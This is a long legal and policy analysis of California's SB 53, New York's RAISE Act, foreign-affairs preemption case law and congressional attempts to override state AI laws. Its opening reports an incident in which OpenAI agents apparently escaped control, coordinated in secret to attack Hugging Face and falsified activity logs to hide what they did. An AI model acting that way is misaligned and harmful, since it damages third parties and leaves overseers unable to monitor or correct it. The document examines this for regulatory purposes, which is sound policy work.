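Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require injuries, deaths or enormous losses. The intrusion otherwise resembled two of those three, because the models escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. But nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. There was also no imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the 24-hour rule didn't apply either.

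That leaves deception, the only kind that requires no harm. It has three conditions:

1. The model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they thought this uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked activity logs described in August are strong evidence that they had.
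2. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so this condition is arguably met as well. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that.
3. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking ability raises the harm a model could do, but so do most improvements in AI, and this attack was a long way from one that injures 50 people.

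The third condition is therefore the main argument for Snow's conclusion, but it could also support the opposite one. Hundreds of agents coordinated in secret, and some falsified the records that their developer would use to check on them. A regulator could reasonably see that as evidence of a greater risk that models will escape control and cause a disaster. SB 53 sets no baseline for deciding whether risk has "materially" increased, and the company is the first to judge its own incident.

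METR and Redwood published their findings after Snow testified, so he may not have known about the logs. Cal OES hasn't publicly changed its view since. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it involved deception or greater risk, yet the company has to report those details only if it did. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would have had the same gap had they been in force. Their 72-hour deadlines apply only to incidents that companies have to report.

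A foreign government might not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. If OpenAI discovered its role just before it went public, SB 53 would have given it until early August to file, about two weeks after the news broke. OpenAI wouldn't have had to explain in the report how it detected the breach, how hard the breach was to stop, or whether there had been earlier warnings. Anyone abroad who read OpenAI's public statements would probably have learned as much as they would have from the report.

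The May incident is more worrying for a foreign government, because the victim was a German website and the public learned of OpenAI's connection from journalists months later. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover that incident either. A confidential report to California could have been useful, since no early public announcement had made it redundant.

### What OpenAI and Wiener wanted changed

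On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defines a potential serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

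That definition would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover an agent that defaces a website without touching confidential information, or one that deceives its developer but stays inside the company's network. The emphasis on training and evaluation is also slightly misplaced, because SB 53 already applies to some incidents involving unreleased models, and the harm requirement would have been just as much of an obstacle if a released model had broken into Hugging Face.

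Arnold and Llerena propose a broader change that would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. State agencies would get the power to write detailed rules and investigate. To limit the burden on companies, deadlines could be longer for incidents that aren't emergencies. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to share what they learn, and they say that sharing selected information with close allies is in the interest of the United States.

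Senator Scott Wiener became more critical as more details emerged. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work wasn't finished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the incident because it offered several ways to trigger state action.

Wiener is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophic harm, including one in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could still have disputed that the incident raised the risk, but the state wouldn't have had to show deception or injury. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, though, and had obvious reasons to defend his earlier bill. SB 1047 would also have improved only the first step, getting the report to the state, and someone would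 still have had to pass it on to a foreign government.

### California's lawsuit and new proposals

California opened an investigation of the Hugging Face incident even without a mandatory report. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can cover matters that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine, such as what OpenAI knew in May and how it responded.

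Bonta sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarizes his claim that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The summary doesn't mention a failure to file an incident report, which is consistent with Snow's testimony that none was due. Allegations of misleading the public can rest on general consumer protection law. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could offer a second basis that doesn't depend on what counts as a critical safety incident.

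The lawsuit may be a better source for a foreign government than an incident report would have been, because court filings are normally public and a French official can read the complaint without asking state or federal officials in the US. But the complaint came about four months after the intrusion and gives one side's case, and judges often let companies keep sensitive documents sealed.

Separately, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). In the same order, he convened a group of outside experts to recommend changes to the state's laws and told agencies to speed up work on two new laws, which cover independent organizations that assess AI systems and a register of AI auditors.

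The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on November 18, after consulting the experts and Cal OES. According to the Governor of California's summary, companies would have to report more types of safety incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also need independent testing throughout training and development, the stage at which the summer's incidents occurred, as well as during deployment.

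None of the recommendations in the Governor's summary addresses where reports may go, whether by sending them to foreign governments or by requiring the state to send them to federal agencies. If the legislature widened the definition of an incident but left the transmission clause alone, Cal OES could send many more reports to federal agencies but would still have no express authority to send any to the Canadian or French government. The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify*, published eight days earlier, likewise lists among California's remaining tasks getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

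The shutdown power would make the question of foreign recipients more pressing. If California ordered a company to switch off a model that hospitals in other countries relied on, those countries' governments would want advance notice, or at least an explanation. A California official might then have to explain a confidential incident to several foreign governments at once.

### How the European Commission found out

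On July 31, two days before the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, senior Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. They did not mention any American government as a source. One official said the companies would send more information and the Commission would consider whether to follow up formally. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* and Euronext both carried the Reuters report of the briefing.

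The companies had good reason to be forthcoming. The Commission could soon fine them or cut off their access to the European market, and could interview their staff during an investigation (McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). A government with less power over them might not have received the same call. It was also easy for OpenAI to be open, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI could hardly expect to keep its own role secret for long.

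The EU's AI Act separately requires companies to report "serious incidents," and the steps they have taken in response, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It isn't clear that the July briefings were meant to satisfy this duty. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems," although the AI Office knew of it and was in informal contact with the company.

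On September 1 the Commission announced that it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, a step that can precede a formal investigation (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, said its requests covered subjects including security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One of the security questions was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

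The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. It was still seeking that information in October, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. A copy of an SB 53 report might not have included it, because California's form has no question about it.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

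They may have a defense, because the AI Act exempts research activities and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the act covers that. By early September, lawmakers and lawyers were asking whether Europe needed to update the act to cover models still being tested, according to MLex (2026). Both California and the EU had therefore written laws that left a company's obligations to them uncertain when a model caused trouble before its release.

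The Commission's experience is evidence that a foreign government with power over AI companies can get information without a state's help. It is weaker evidence about the hospital case. The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so nobody abroad needed a warning within hours. The incident also did not show whether Cal OES would share a report with the federal government, or whether the federal government would pass it on, because Cal OES had no known report to share. A company facing lawsuits over patients' deaths might also be much slower to contact the Commission than OpenAI was.

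Europe could even begin sending the United States information about American companies. Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, the Commission may share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have made confidentiality agreements with it. Arnold and Llerena expect the AI Office to receive material that would help protect people in the United States, and they urge the government to set up such an arrangement. A federal agency would be the natural partner. California could try to make its own agreement with the Commission, but that would raise the same Compact Clause questions as any exchange with a foreign government. Without its own agreement, the state would have to ask the federal government what a San Francisco company had told the Commission.

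## Whether state reporting laws intrude on federal foreign policy

OpenAI and Anthropic informed the European Commission themselves, so no state had to contact a foreign government. But a state law can interfere with foreign relations even when state officials deal only with companies. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that only required insurers to disclose information, because it undercut arrangements the President had negotiated with Germany and other countries. An AI developer or the US Justice Department could try the same argument against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

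Foreign affairs preemption can invalidate a state law that conflicts with a particular federal foreign policy. It can also invalidate one that amounts to a foreign policy of the state's own, even if no federal policy opposes it. Lawyers call the first conflict preemption and the second field preemption, as in domestic cases, but here a treaty or presidential agreement can preempt state law as a federal statute would.

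### Foreign residents, foreign heirs and trade with Burma

A dispute over a duty to register with a state did much to shape the doctrine. In 1939 Pennsylvania required adult foreigners to register every year, pay a dollar and carry an identity card. Congress created a national register the following year but didn't require anyone to carry a card. In Hines v. Davidowitz (1941), the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not enforce its law.

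Lawyers still quote the opinion's statement that federal power over foreign relations must be "left entirely free from local interference." The decision was narrower than that statement, because a federal statute already covered the subject. Denning and Ramsey's *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi and Executive Preemption in Foreign Affairs* (2004) classes it as a case of a statute overriding state law. Pennsylvania's law also applied only to foreigners, whose governments might object to how the state treated them.

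In Zschernig v. Miller (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law that conflicted with no federal statute or policy. The law let foreigners abroad inherit property only if their country gave Americans similar rights and would let the heirs keep what they received. An Oregon resident's relatives in East Germany challenged it. The federal government told the Court that the law did not unduly interfere with diplomacy, but the Court held that it intruded on foreign affairs because state judges had been using such laws to judge whether foreign governments respected property rights and whether their ambassadors were credible.

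The Burma case, Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000), again involved a federal statute. Massachusetts had barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions and let the President adjust them. The state's boycott left the President with less to bargain with. The Court also had evidence that the boycott had caused diplomatic trouble. Allies had protested, and Japan and the European Union had filed complaints at the World Trade Organization.

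### The Holocaust insurance law

American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003) is the closest precedent for a challenge to state AI reporting laws. Many European Jews bought life insurance before the Second World War. The Nazi government confiscated many of the policies, and after the war insurers often turned survivors away for lack of documents. In 1999 California passed the Holocaust Victim Insurance Relief Act, which required any insurer doing business in the state to disclose all the policies that it or a related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The details, including beneficiaries' names, would go into a public register, and an insurer that refused to disclose them would lose its California license.

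The Clinton administration preferred to negotiate. In July 2000 the President and the German Chancellor signed an agreement under which Germany would set up a foundation with 10 billion marks to compensate victims of German companies. In return, the US government would tell American courts that it wanted the foundation to be the only forum for claims against those companies, and would use its "best efforts" to get the states to respect the arrangement. Insurance claims would go to an international commission, which relied on insurers to search their files voluntarily. The United States made similar agreements with Austria and France. All were executive agreements, which a President can make without the Senate's approval.

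Deputy Treasury Secretary Stuart Eizenstat had warned California in November 1999 that its law was damaging the commission and could cause the German deal to fail. The state's insurance commissioner said he would enforce the law fully, and a group of insurers and their trade association sued.

The insurers won by five votes to four. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice David Souter acknowledged that the agreements contained no clause overriding state law. He thought California's law was overridden anyway, because the President had consistently tried to persuade European insurers while California was threatening them. The state was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves." Souter refused to consider which approach would work better. He also thought California's own interest was weak, because a law meant to protect insurance customers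 would be unlikely to single out European policies at least 55 years old.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by Justices Stevens, Scalia and Thomas. She pointed out that the law required only disclosure and did not make insurers pay anyone or authorize any lawsuit. Survivors could take what they learned to the international commission. According to evidence in another case, the commission had resolved only 797 of 77,000 claims by November 2001. None of the executive agreements mentioned public disclosure, and Ginsburg would not accept letters and testimony from officials as a substitute. She would have reserved foreign affairs preemption for cases in which the President had "spoken clearly to the issue at hand."

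Denning and Ramsey go further than the dissent, arguing that the majority invented a new presidential power. Before 2003, they write, a President who wanted to remove a troublesome state law usually had to win over Congress or get a treaty through the Senate. Ramsey had advised California's insurance department during the case, but Souter's majority opinion supports their criticism by relying heavily on what executive officials said. Under that opinion, California also can't save SB 53 just by pointing out that the law only requires reporting.

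### Armenian claims and the second Quebec ruling

Souter left open whether a state law can be preempted even if it does not conflict with federal policy. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal trial judges in California, decided that it can. The leading case is Judge Susan Graber's opinion in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung AG* (2012). California had let the heirs of Armenian genocide victims bring insurance claims decades after the deadline. Opinio Juris' *Ninth Circuit Embraces Foreign Affairs Field Preemption* (2012) noted that the law did not clearly conflict with any federal law. The federal government had only been reluctant to recognize the genocide formally, for fear of offending Turkey.

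All eleven judges voted to strike down the law. Under Graber's test, a state law fails if it has no serious claim to address a traditional state responsibility and intrudes on the federal foreign affairs power. Judges must look for the law's "real purpose," so California could not save its law by calling it insurance regulation. The law covered only policies issued in Europe and Asia between 1875 and 1923, named one group of victims and accused a foreign state of genocide.

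Graber herself called field preemption "a rarely invoked doctrine." The Ninth Circuit later showed the doctrine's limits in 2016, when it let the city of Glendale keep a memorial to women whom Japan's army had forced into sexual slavery, even though the memorial had angered Japanese officials.

In July 2020, Judge Shubb applied these precedents to California's carbon market with Quebec, four months after he had rejected the government's treaty and compact arguments. Legal Planet reports that the Trump administration accused the state of pursuing "an independent foreign policy" on greenhouse gases. Shubb's second ruling, *United States of America v. State of California* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2020), found no conflict because the government could not identify an express policy that the market violated. President Trump had announced that the country would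 leave the Paris climate accord and seek a better deal, but Shubb held that a plan to negotiate was not yet a policy.

California came closer to losing on field preemption. Shubb found that California had gone beyond a state's traditional responsibilities, because its climate statute told officials to work with "other nations" and the legislature wanted to encourage other countries to act. The state still won, because the federal government also had to prove an intrusion on federal power, and it had no concrete evidence that the market had weakened the President's bargaining position. Shubb called its fears "hypothetical or speculative." The federal government appealed but dropped the case after President Biden took office, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

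### The "one voice" test

A separate line of cases rests on Congress's power over foreign commerce. Los Angeles County taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers, which Japan already taxed in full. In Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles (1979), the Supreme Court struck down the county's tax, partly because it prevented the federal government from "speaking with one voice" on foreign trade.

This test has been much easier for states to pass since Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board (1994). California calculated the tax that multinational companies owed by starting from their worldwide income. The Court upheld this method, although Britain and other allies had protested and federal officials had criticized it too. Congress knew about the dispute and had considered bills to ban the method, but had never passed one. Statements by executive officials could not take the place of a statute,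 because the Constitution gives power over foreign commerce to Congress, not the President.

In Garamendi, Souter distinguished Barclays on the ground that the President has the lead role in foreign policy. A company challenging SB 53 would therefore argue that the law interferes with diplomacy, while California would defend it as industry regulation. The Trump administration included a foreign commerce claim in its suit over the Quebec market but later withdrew the claim.

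### The case against the state laws

A lawyer challenging SB 53 and the RAISE Act would start with national security. Both laws cover models that help build biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the leading American developers are competing with Chinese ones in a technology that matters to both countries' armed forces. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the proposed moratorium on state AI laws by calling the bill that contained it "non-negotiable for our national security," according to California Insider's *California AG Urges Senate Not to Override State AI Regulations*.

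The lawyer would then point to the President's stated policy. Jung (2026), in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, quotes Trump's November 2025 declaration that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. The executive order that followed in December calls for a "minimally burdensome" standard. The federal government has relied largely on cooperation, including CAISI's testing agreements and the voluntary framework for early access to models. President Clinton also wanted companies to cooperate voluntarily, while California threatened them with penalties.

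To win, the lawyer would also have to show that the state laws hinder the President, and there are several plausible arguments for this. State offices would hold accounts of how the most powerful American models misbehave, and Chinese spies might find those offices easier to break into than a classified federal network. The reports could also weaken the President in negotiations. If the United States offered to trade information about loss-of-control incidents with China, the offer would be worth less once California had published a yearly summary of them. Developers who know that a state attorney general could use their reports in a lawsuit may also become less candid with everyone, including federal officials.

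### Why the challenge would probably fail

The national security argument is too broad. States inspect chemical plants and license hospitals that matter to national defense, and nobody considers this foreign policy. The Ninth Circuit's test depends on a law's purpose, and the AI laws aim to prevent deaths, injuries and huge property losses. They apply to any developer above the computing threshold, whatever its nationality, so a Chinese company covered by them would have to file the same reports as OpenAI. State officials can apply them without judging any foreign government.

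The differences from the 1999 insurance law are considerable:

| | Holocaust Victim Insurance Relief Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What companies disclose | Policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945 | Serious incidents, and summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Who can see it | Anyone, through a public register | State officials and whoever they may pass it to |
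| Penalty | Loss of the license to do business in the state | Civil penalties for large developers |
| Competing federal policy | Executive agreements with Germany, Austria and France | An executive order and voluntary arrangements with developers |
| Foreign objections | Germany and Switzerland protested | None publicly known |

The weakest point in California's position is its law's reach, because the law counts harm anywhere in the world. A challenger would argue that California has no legitimate interest in a death in Lyon, and Shubb did hold California's international aims for its carbon market against the state. But a model that kills patients in Lyon could also kill patients in Oakland, so the state has its own reason to want the report. Politicians' boasts about leading the world on AI safety should matter less, because Shubb again disregarded such statements.

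The argument from presidential policy is weaker. Souter relied on signed agreements with foreign governments, whereas the December 2025 order is an instruction to federal agencies. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the order, argues that the federal government does not displace state laws merely by preferring a different policy; Congress normally has to act.

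Breedon (2007) points out that if a President could override state law just by stating a foreign policy on the same subject, a state's mandatory limits on greenhouse gases would have to give way to a President's preference for voluntary ones. Carmakers made a similar argument against California's emission rules, and a federal judge rejected it in 2007.

Medellín v. Texas (2008) is the best precedent for the states. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States broke a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexicans facing the death penalty that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to reconsider the cases. Texas refused to do so for one of the men, José Medellín, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that the treaties did not bind state courts without a statute from Congress, and that the President could not make them binding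 on his own. The Court accepted that Bush had compelling diplomatic reasons for his order. It also described the earlier cases on executive agreements, including Garamendi, as covering a "narrow set of circumstances," namely settling civil claims involving foreigners.

An order about AI does not settle claims, and this President does not even have an international court's judgment to enforce. Still, Medellín may help the states less than they would like. Noorbaloochi (2015) argues that its facts were so unusual that courts should not extend it to cases like the Armenian one. Bush was trying to direct state courts in criminal cases, which is more intrusive than asking a judge to set aside a regulatory law. A court could accept that distinction and still uphold SB 53, because it would have to find an actual foreign policy before deciding how much weight to give that policy.

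Congress's record also helps the states. In Garamendi, Souter noted that Congress had done nothing to express disapproval of the President's policy. On AI, the Senate has voted down a moratorium that would have given the administration much of what it wants. That looks more like Barclays, where Congress had considered overriding California but did not.

On obstruction, federal policy has moved closer to the states'. Since October 2026 the White House's task force has said that companies must disclose incidents, so the administration would have trouble arguing that compulsory reporting damages its diplomacy. A shared goal is not a complete defense, because Souter held that a state pursuing the President's goal can still undermine the President's means of reaching it. But a developer can file reports with both governments. Both state laws also allow officials to accept a federal reporting standard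 in place of the state's, and SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

The states still decide whether a federal standard is good enough, which a judge might hold against them. Even so, a challenger would need evidence of the kind the Court had in the Burma case. The risk that China might steal the reports is real but so far speculative. Foreign governments are also unlikely to complain about incident reporting when the EU requires it too.

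### Whether anyone has made this argument

No litigant appears to have challenged a state AI law on foreign affairs grounds, and no scholar appears to have set out the full foreign affairs case against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Opponents have concentrated on the burden on interstate commerce, as a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* does. Politicians such as Lutnick have used national security rhetoric, but to ask for legislation. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the December order responds to national security threats and global competition, but most of the essay's analysis concerns interstate commerce.

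It makes sense that the foreign affairs claim has been neglected, because it is strongest when the State Department can explain which negotiation the state law has damaged, and the administration has not publicly identified one. Private companies can also bring the claim, as insurers did in 2003, but they would still want the federal government's support.

A developer can raise preemption as a defense without suing first, so the California Department of Justice's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce the first ruling. The defense would be awkward for OpenAI, which asked California to strengthen SB 53 three months before the suit. It would also be weaker if the state relied on general consumer protection law, which applies to every business. A challenge to the RAISE Act would probably go to federal judges in New York, who don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's test.

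### If the United States made an agreement on AI

An international agreement would give the federal government the express policy it lacked in the Quebec case. California conceded in that case that a future treaty would override inconsistent state laws.

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, but the Senate has not approved it, and a President's signature alone might not be enough to override state law. Even a treaty that the Senate approves may need a statute from Congress before courts can enforce it against a state, as the Supreme Court held in Medellín v. Texas. The convention would probably support the states' case anyway, since it commits governments to assessing the risks of AI and making its use more transparent.

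Suppose the United States and China agreed to share information about loss-of-control incidents confidentially. A developer could still report to Cal OES, so the duty to report would probably remain valid. The federal government would have a much better case against a detailed annual report on the same incidents, or against DFS sending the underlying documents to another country. A court could forbid those disclosures and leave developers' duties in place.

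An agreement modeled on the German one in Garamendi would be a greater threat to state reporting laws. The President might promise that developers who reported voluntarily to a new international body would not have to report to American states. SB 53 would then obstruct the agreement about as directly as California's insurance law obstructed the German one. The states could reply that Garamendi concerned wartime claims, which Presidents have settled for generations, and that regulating a domestic industry is a job for Congress. A cautious President would put an express override of state law in the agreement and ask the Senate or Congress to approve it.

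### If a state began sending reports abroad

Sending reports to foreign governments would give the federal government a new reason to sue, but it wouldn't necessarily invalidate developers' duty to report. If DFS sent an incident report to France, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop further transfers. It might argue that the RAISE Act's reference to "other governmental entities" cannot constitutionally include foreign ones. Even if that argument succeeded, developers would still have to file their reports with DFS.

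The case could depend on how a state chose the recipients. A rule that DFS warns any country whose hospitals are under attack depends only on the danger. If DFS shared reports with democracies but refused to share them with China, state officials would be judging foreign governments, much as Oregon's judges did. Yet no New York official would want to give China a confidential account of a dangerous model. DFS would need a neutral reason to refuse, such as whether the recipient had agreed to keep the report secret and could be trusted to do so. Deciding whom to trust would be hard without making the same political judgments. DFS could largely avoid the problem by writing warnings for the victims that leave out details about the model.

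Federal objections would also carry more weight once a state was dealing with foreign governments. If the State Department wrote that a transfer had disrupted a particular negotiation, its letter would be the kind of evidence that Shubb found missing. Eizenstat's letters to California served as such evidence in 2003. A state that ignored such a letter would be taking a serious legal risk, except perhaps when people were in immediate danger.

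If California added foreign governments to SB 53's list of recipients, a judge could also treat the new wording as evidence that the law had a foreign purpose, much as Shubb counted the words "other nations" against the state's climate statute. The legislature could reduce this risk by putting the power to share reports with foreign governments in a separate section, limiting it to emergencies and requiring notice to the State Department. If a court then struck down that section, developers would still have to report to Cal OES.

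## Attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws

A court is unlikely to strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act on foreign affairs grounds, but Congress could override both with one sentence in a statute. Members have been trying to pass such a law since May 2025, so far without success. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have made state incident reporting unenforceable without replacing it. The main House bills of 2026 would instead have developers report to the Commerce Department, so the reports would at least go to the government that conducts foreign relations.

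### Why Congress has the clearest power

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. AI companies sell access to the same models in every state and in much of the world, so Congress can clearly regulate them. If Congress also bars the states from regulating them, a judge only has to decide which state laws the statute covers. Nobody has to show that SB 53 damaged a negotiation or that the President has a settled foreign policy on AI.

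A bare ban on state AI laws might still conflict with Murphy v. NCAA, the sports betting case, because it would give orders to state legislatures without regulating any private company. But in the same opinion the Court accepted the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, also worded as an order to the states, because in effect it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes. Defenders of a bare ban would argue that it gives developers a similar right to work free of state AI rules. They might well win, but a bill that also regulates developers would avoid the problem.

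The bigger obstacle has been a lack of votes. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, so a party with a narrow majority can't override state laws by itself.

### The 2025 moratorium

House Republicans tried to get around the 60-vote requirement by putting a moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The House passed the bill by one vote on May 22. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It put no safety duties on developers. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had passed yet, but the moratorium also covered future laws, so California would have had no enforceable incident reporting until 2035.

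The Senate's rules for budget bills exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. His first version put states' shares of a $42 billion program at risk. A later one applied to $500 million in new funding, though critics feared that its wording still covered the older money. A state could have kept its AI laws by refusing the money. California, for example, could have gone ahead with SB 53 if it accepted losing funds for some rural internet connections. The House text would not have given it that choice.

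Supporters noted that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and argued that fifty sets of rules would crush small companies and help China catch up. Cruz compared the plan to a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. Opponents replied that Congress was offering no rules of its own. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the House text, and 17 Republican governors later asked Senate leaders to remove the moratorium.

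The coalition split over protections that Republican states had already passed. Senator Marsha Blackburn represented Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, images and voices. But exempt laws still could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics warned that companies would use those words to challenge them. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in moving to strike the whole provision.

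The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the provision, with only Senator Thom Tillis voting to keep it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the provision once they knew they had lost. The debate was mostly about children, artists and consumers. None of the exceptions in the compromise would have preserved a duty to report AI incidents.

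### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again that November, this time through the annual defense authorization bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he was considering adding preemption to the bill, and President Trump publicly urged Congress to do so.

The defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and many Republicans in the states still objected. In a new letter, 36 attorneys general asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the best place for the measure, and the final text left it out. The leaders never published an agreed text, so it's unclear whether they would have replaced state incident reports with federal ones. Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws a few days later.

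### Two proposals in March 2026

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework of legislative recommendations. It asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. States would keep their general laws, their child protection laws, and control over where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI. The White House opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

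One of the framework's reasons for preemption was that AI development affects foreign policy and national security. This argument is easier to make to Congress than to a court, because Congress can act on a general worry. The framework did not recommend a federal incident reporting duty to replace the state duties, so a law that followed it closely would have left foreign governments in much the same position as the 2025 moratorium would have.

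Blackburn published her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the same month. She had helped defeat the moratorium because it offered no federal protection, and she now proposed to combine preemption with federal duties. Her draft would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, while making developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm and adding protections for children and artists. It covered so much that almost every interest group could object to some part of it.

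### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious bipartisan attempt on June 4, 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to a LawAI commentary, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

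Their 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, took much of its safety section from the state laws. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to CAISI, which the draft would establish by statute. The list is broader than California's in one important way, because it covers any unauthorized access to a model's weights, any loss of control and any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures," even if no one is hurt. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified, and so would the theft of an unreleased model's weights.

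The draft leaves out deception by a model, and it would not require developers with $50 million or less in annual revenue to report. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell yet could therefore lose control of a powerful model without having to tell CAISI.

The developer would have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office says this report goes to CAISI, but the draft's text sends it to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction." The 15-day rule also has an exception for these urgent cases. A developer could therefore argue that it has to report the hospital attack only to the Oakland police and never to CAISI. The sponsors surely didn't intend this, and a few words would fix it.

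The reporting provisions don't authorize CAISI to send incident reports to foreign governments. CAISI must limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know the information," and the draft names no other agencies to receive reports, so even CISA would have to rely on that phrase. The draft's international provisions cover routine cooperation, such as CAISI coordinating with its foreign counterparts on testing and standards. According to the summary from Obernolte's office, the Energy Department and NIST would also form coalitions with like-minded governments to promote technical standards and share good cybersecurity practices. China could join these coalitions only if the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with World Trade Organization rules.

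CAISI could still warn Canada, since federal agencies talk to foreign governments without a statute for each conversation. Sending the report itself would be harder, because the draft would give CAISI far more confidential information but not the legal authorization that the Trade Secrets Act requires for sharing it.

### What the draft would do to the state laws

Under the draft Great American AI Act, no state could, for three years, "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. States would keep their general laws and any rules that apply after a company deploys a model. The law firm DLA Piper's client alert *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt the state frontier laws. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 the most, but warns that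 many state laws don't separate development from deployment.

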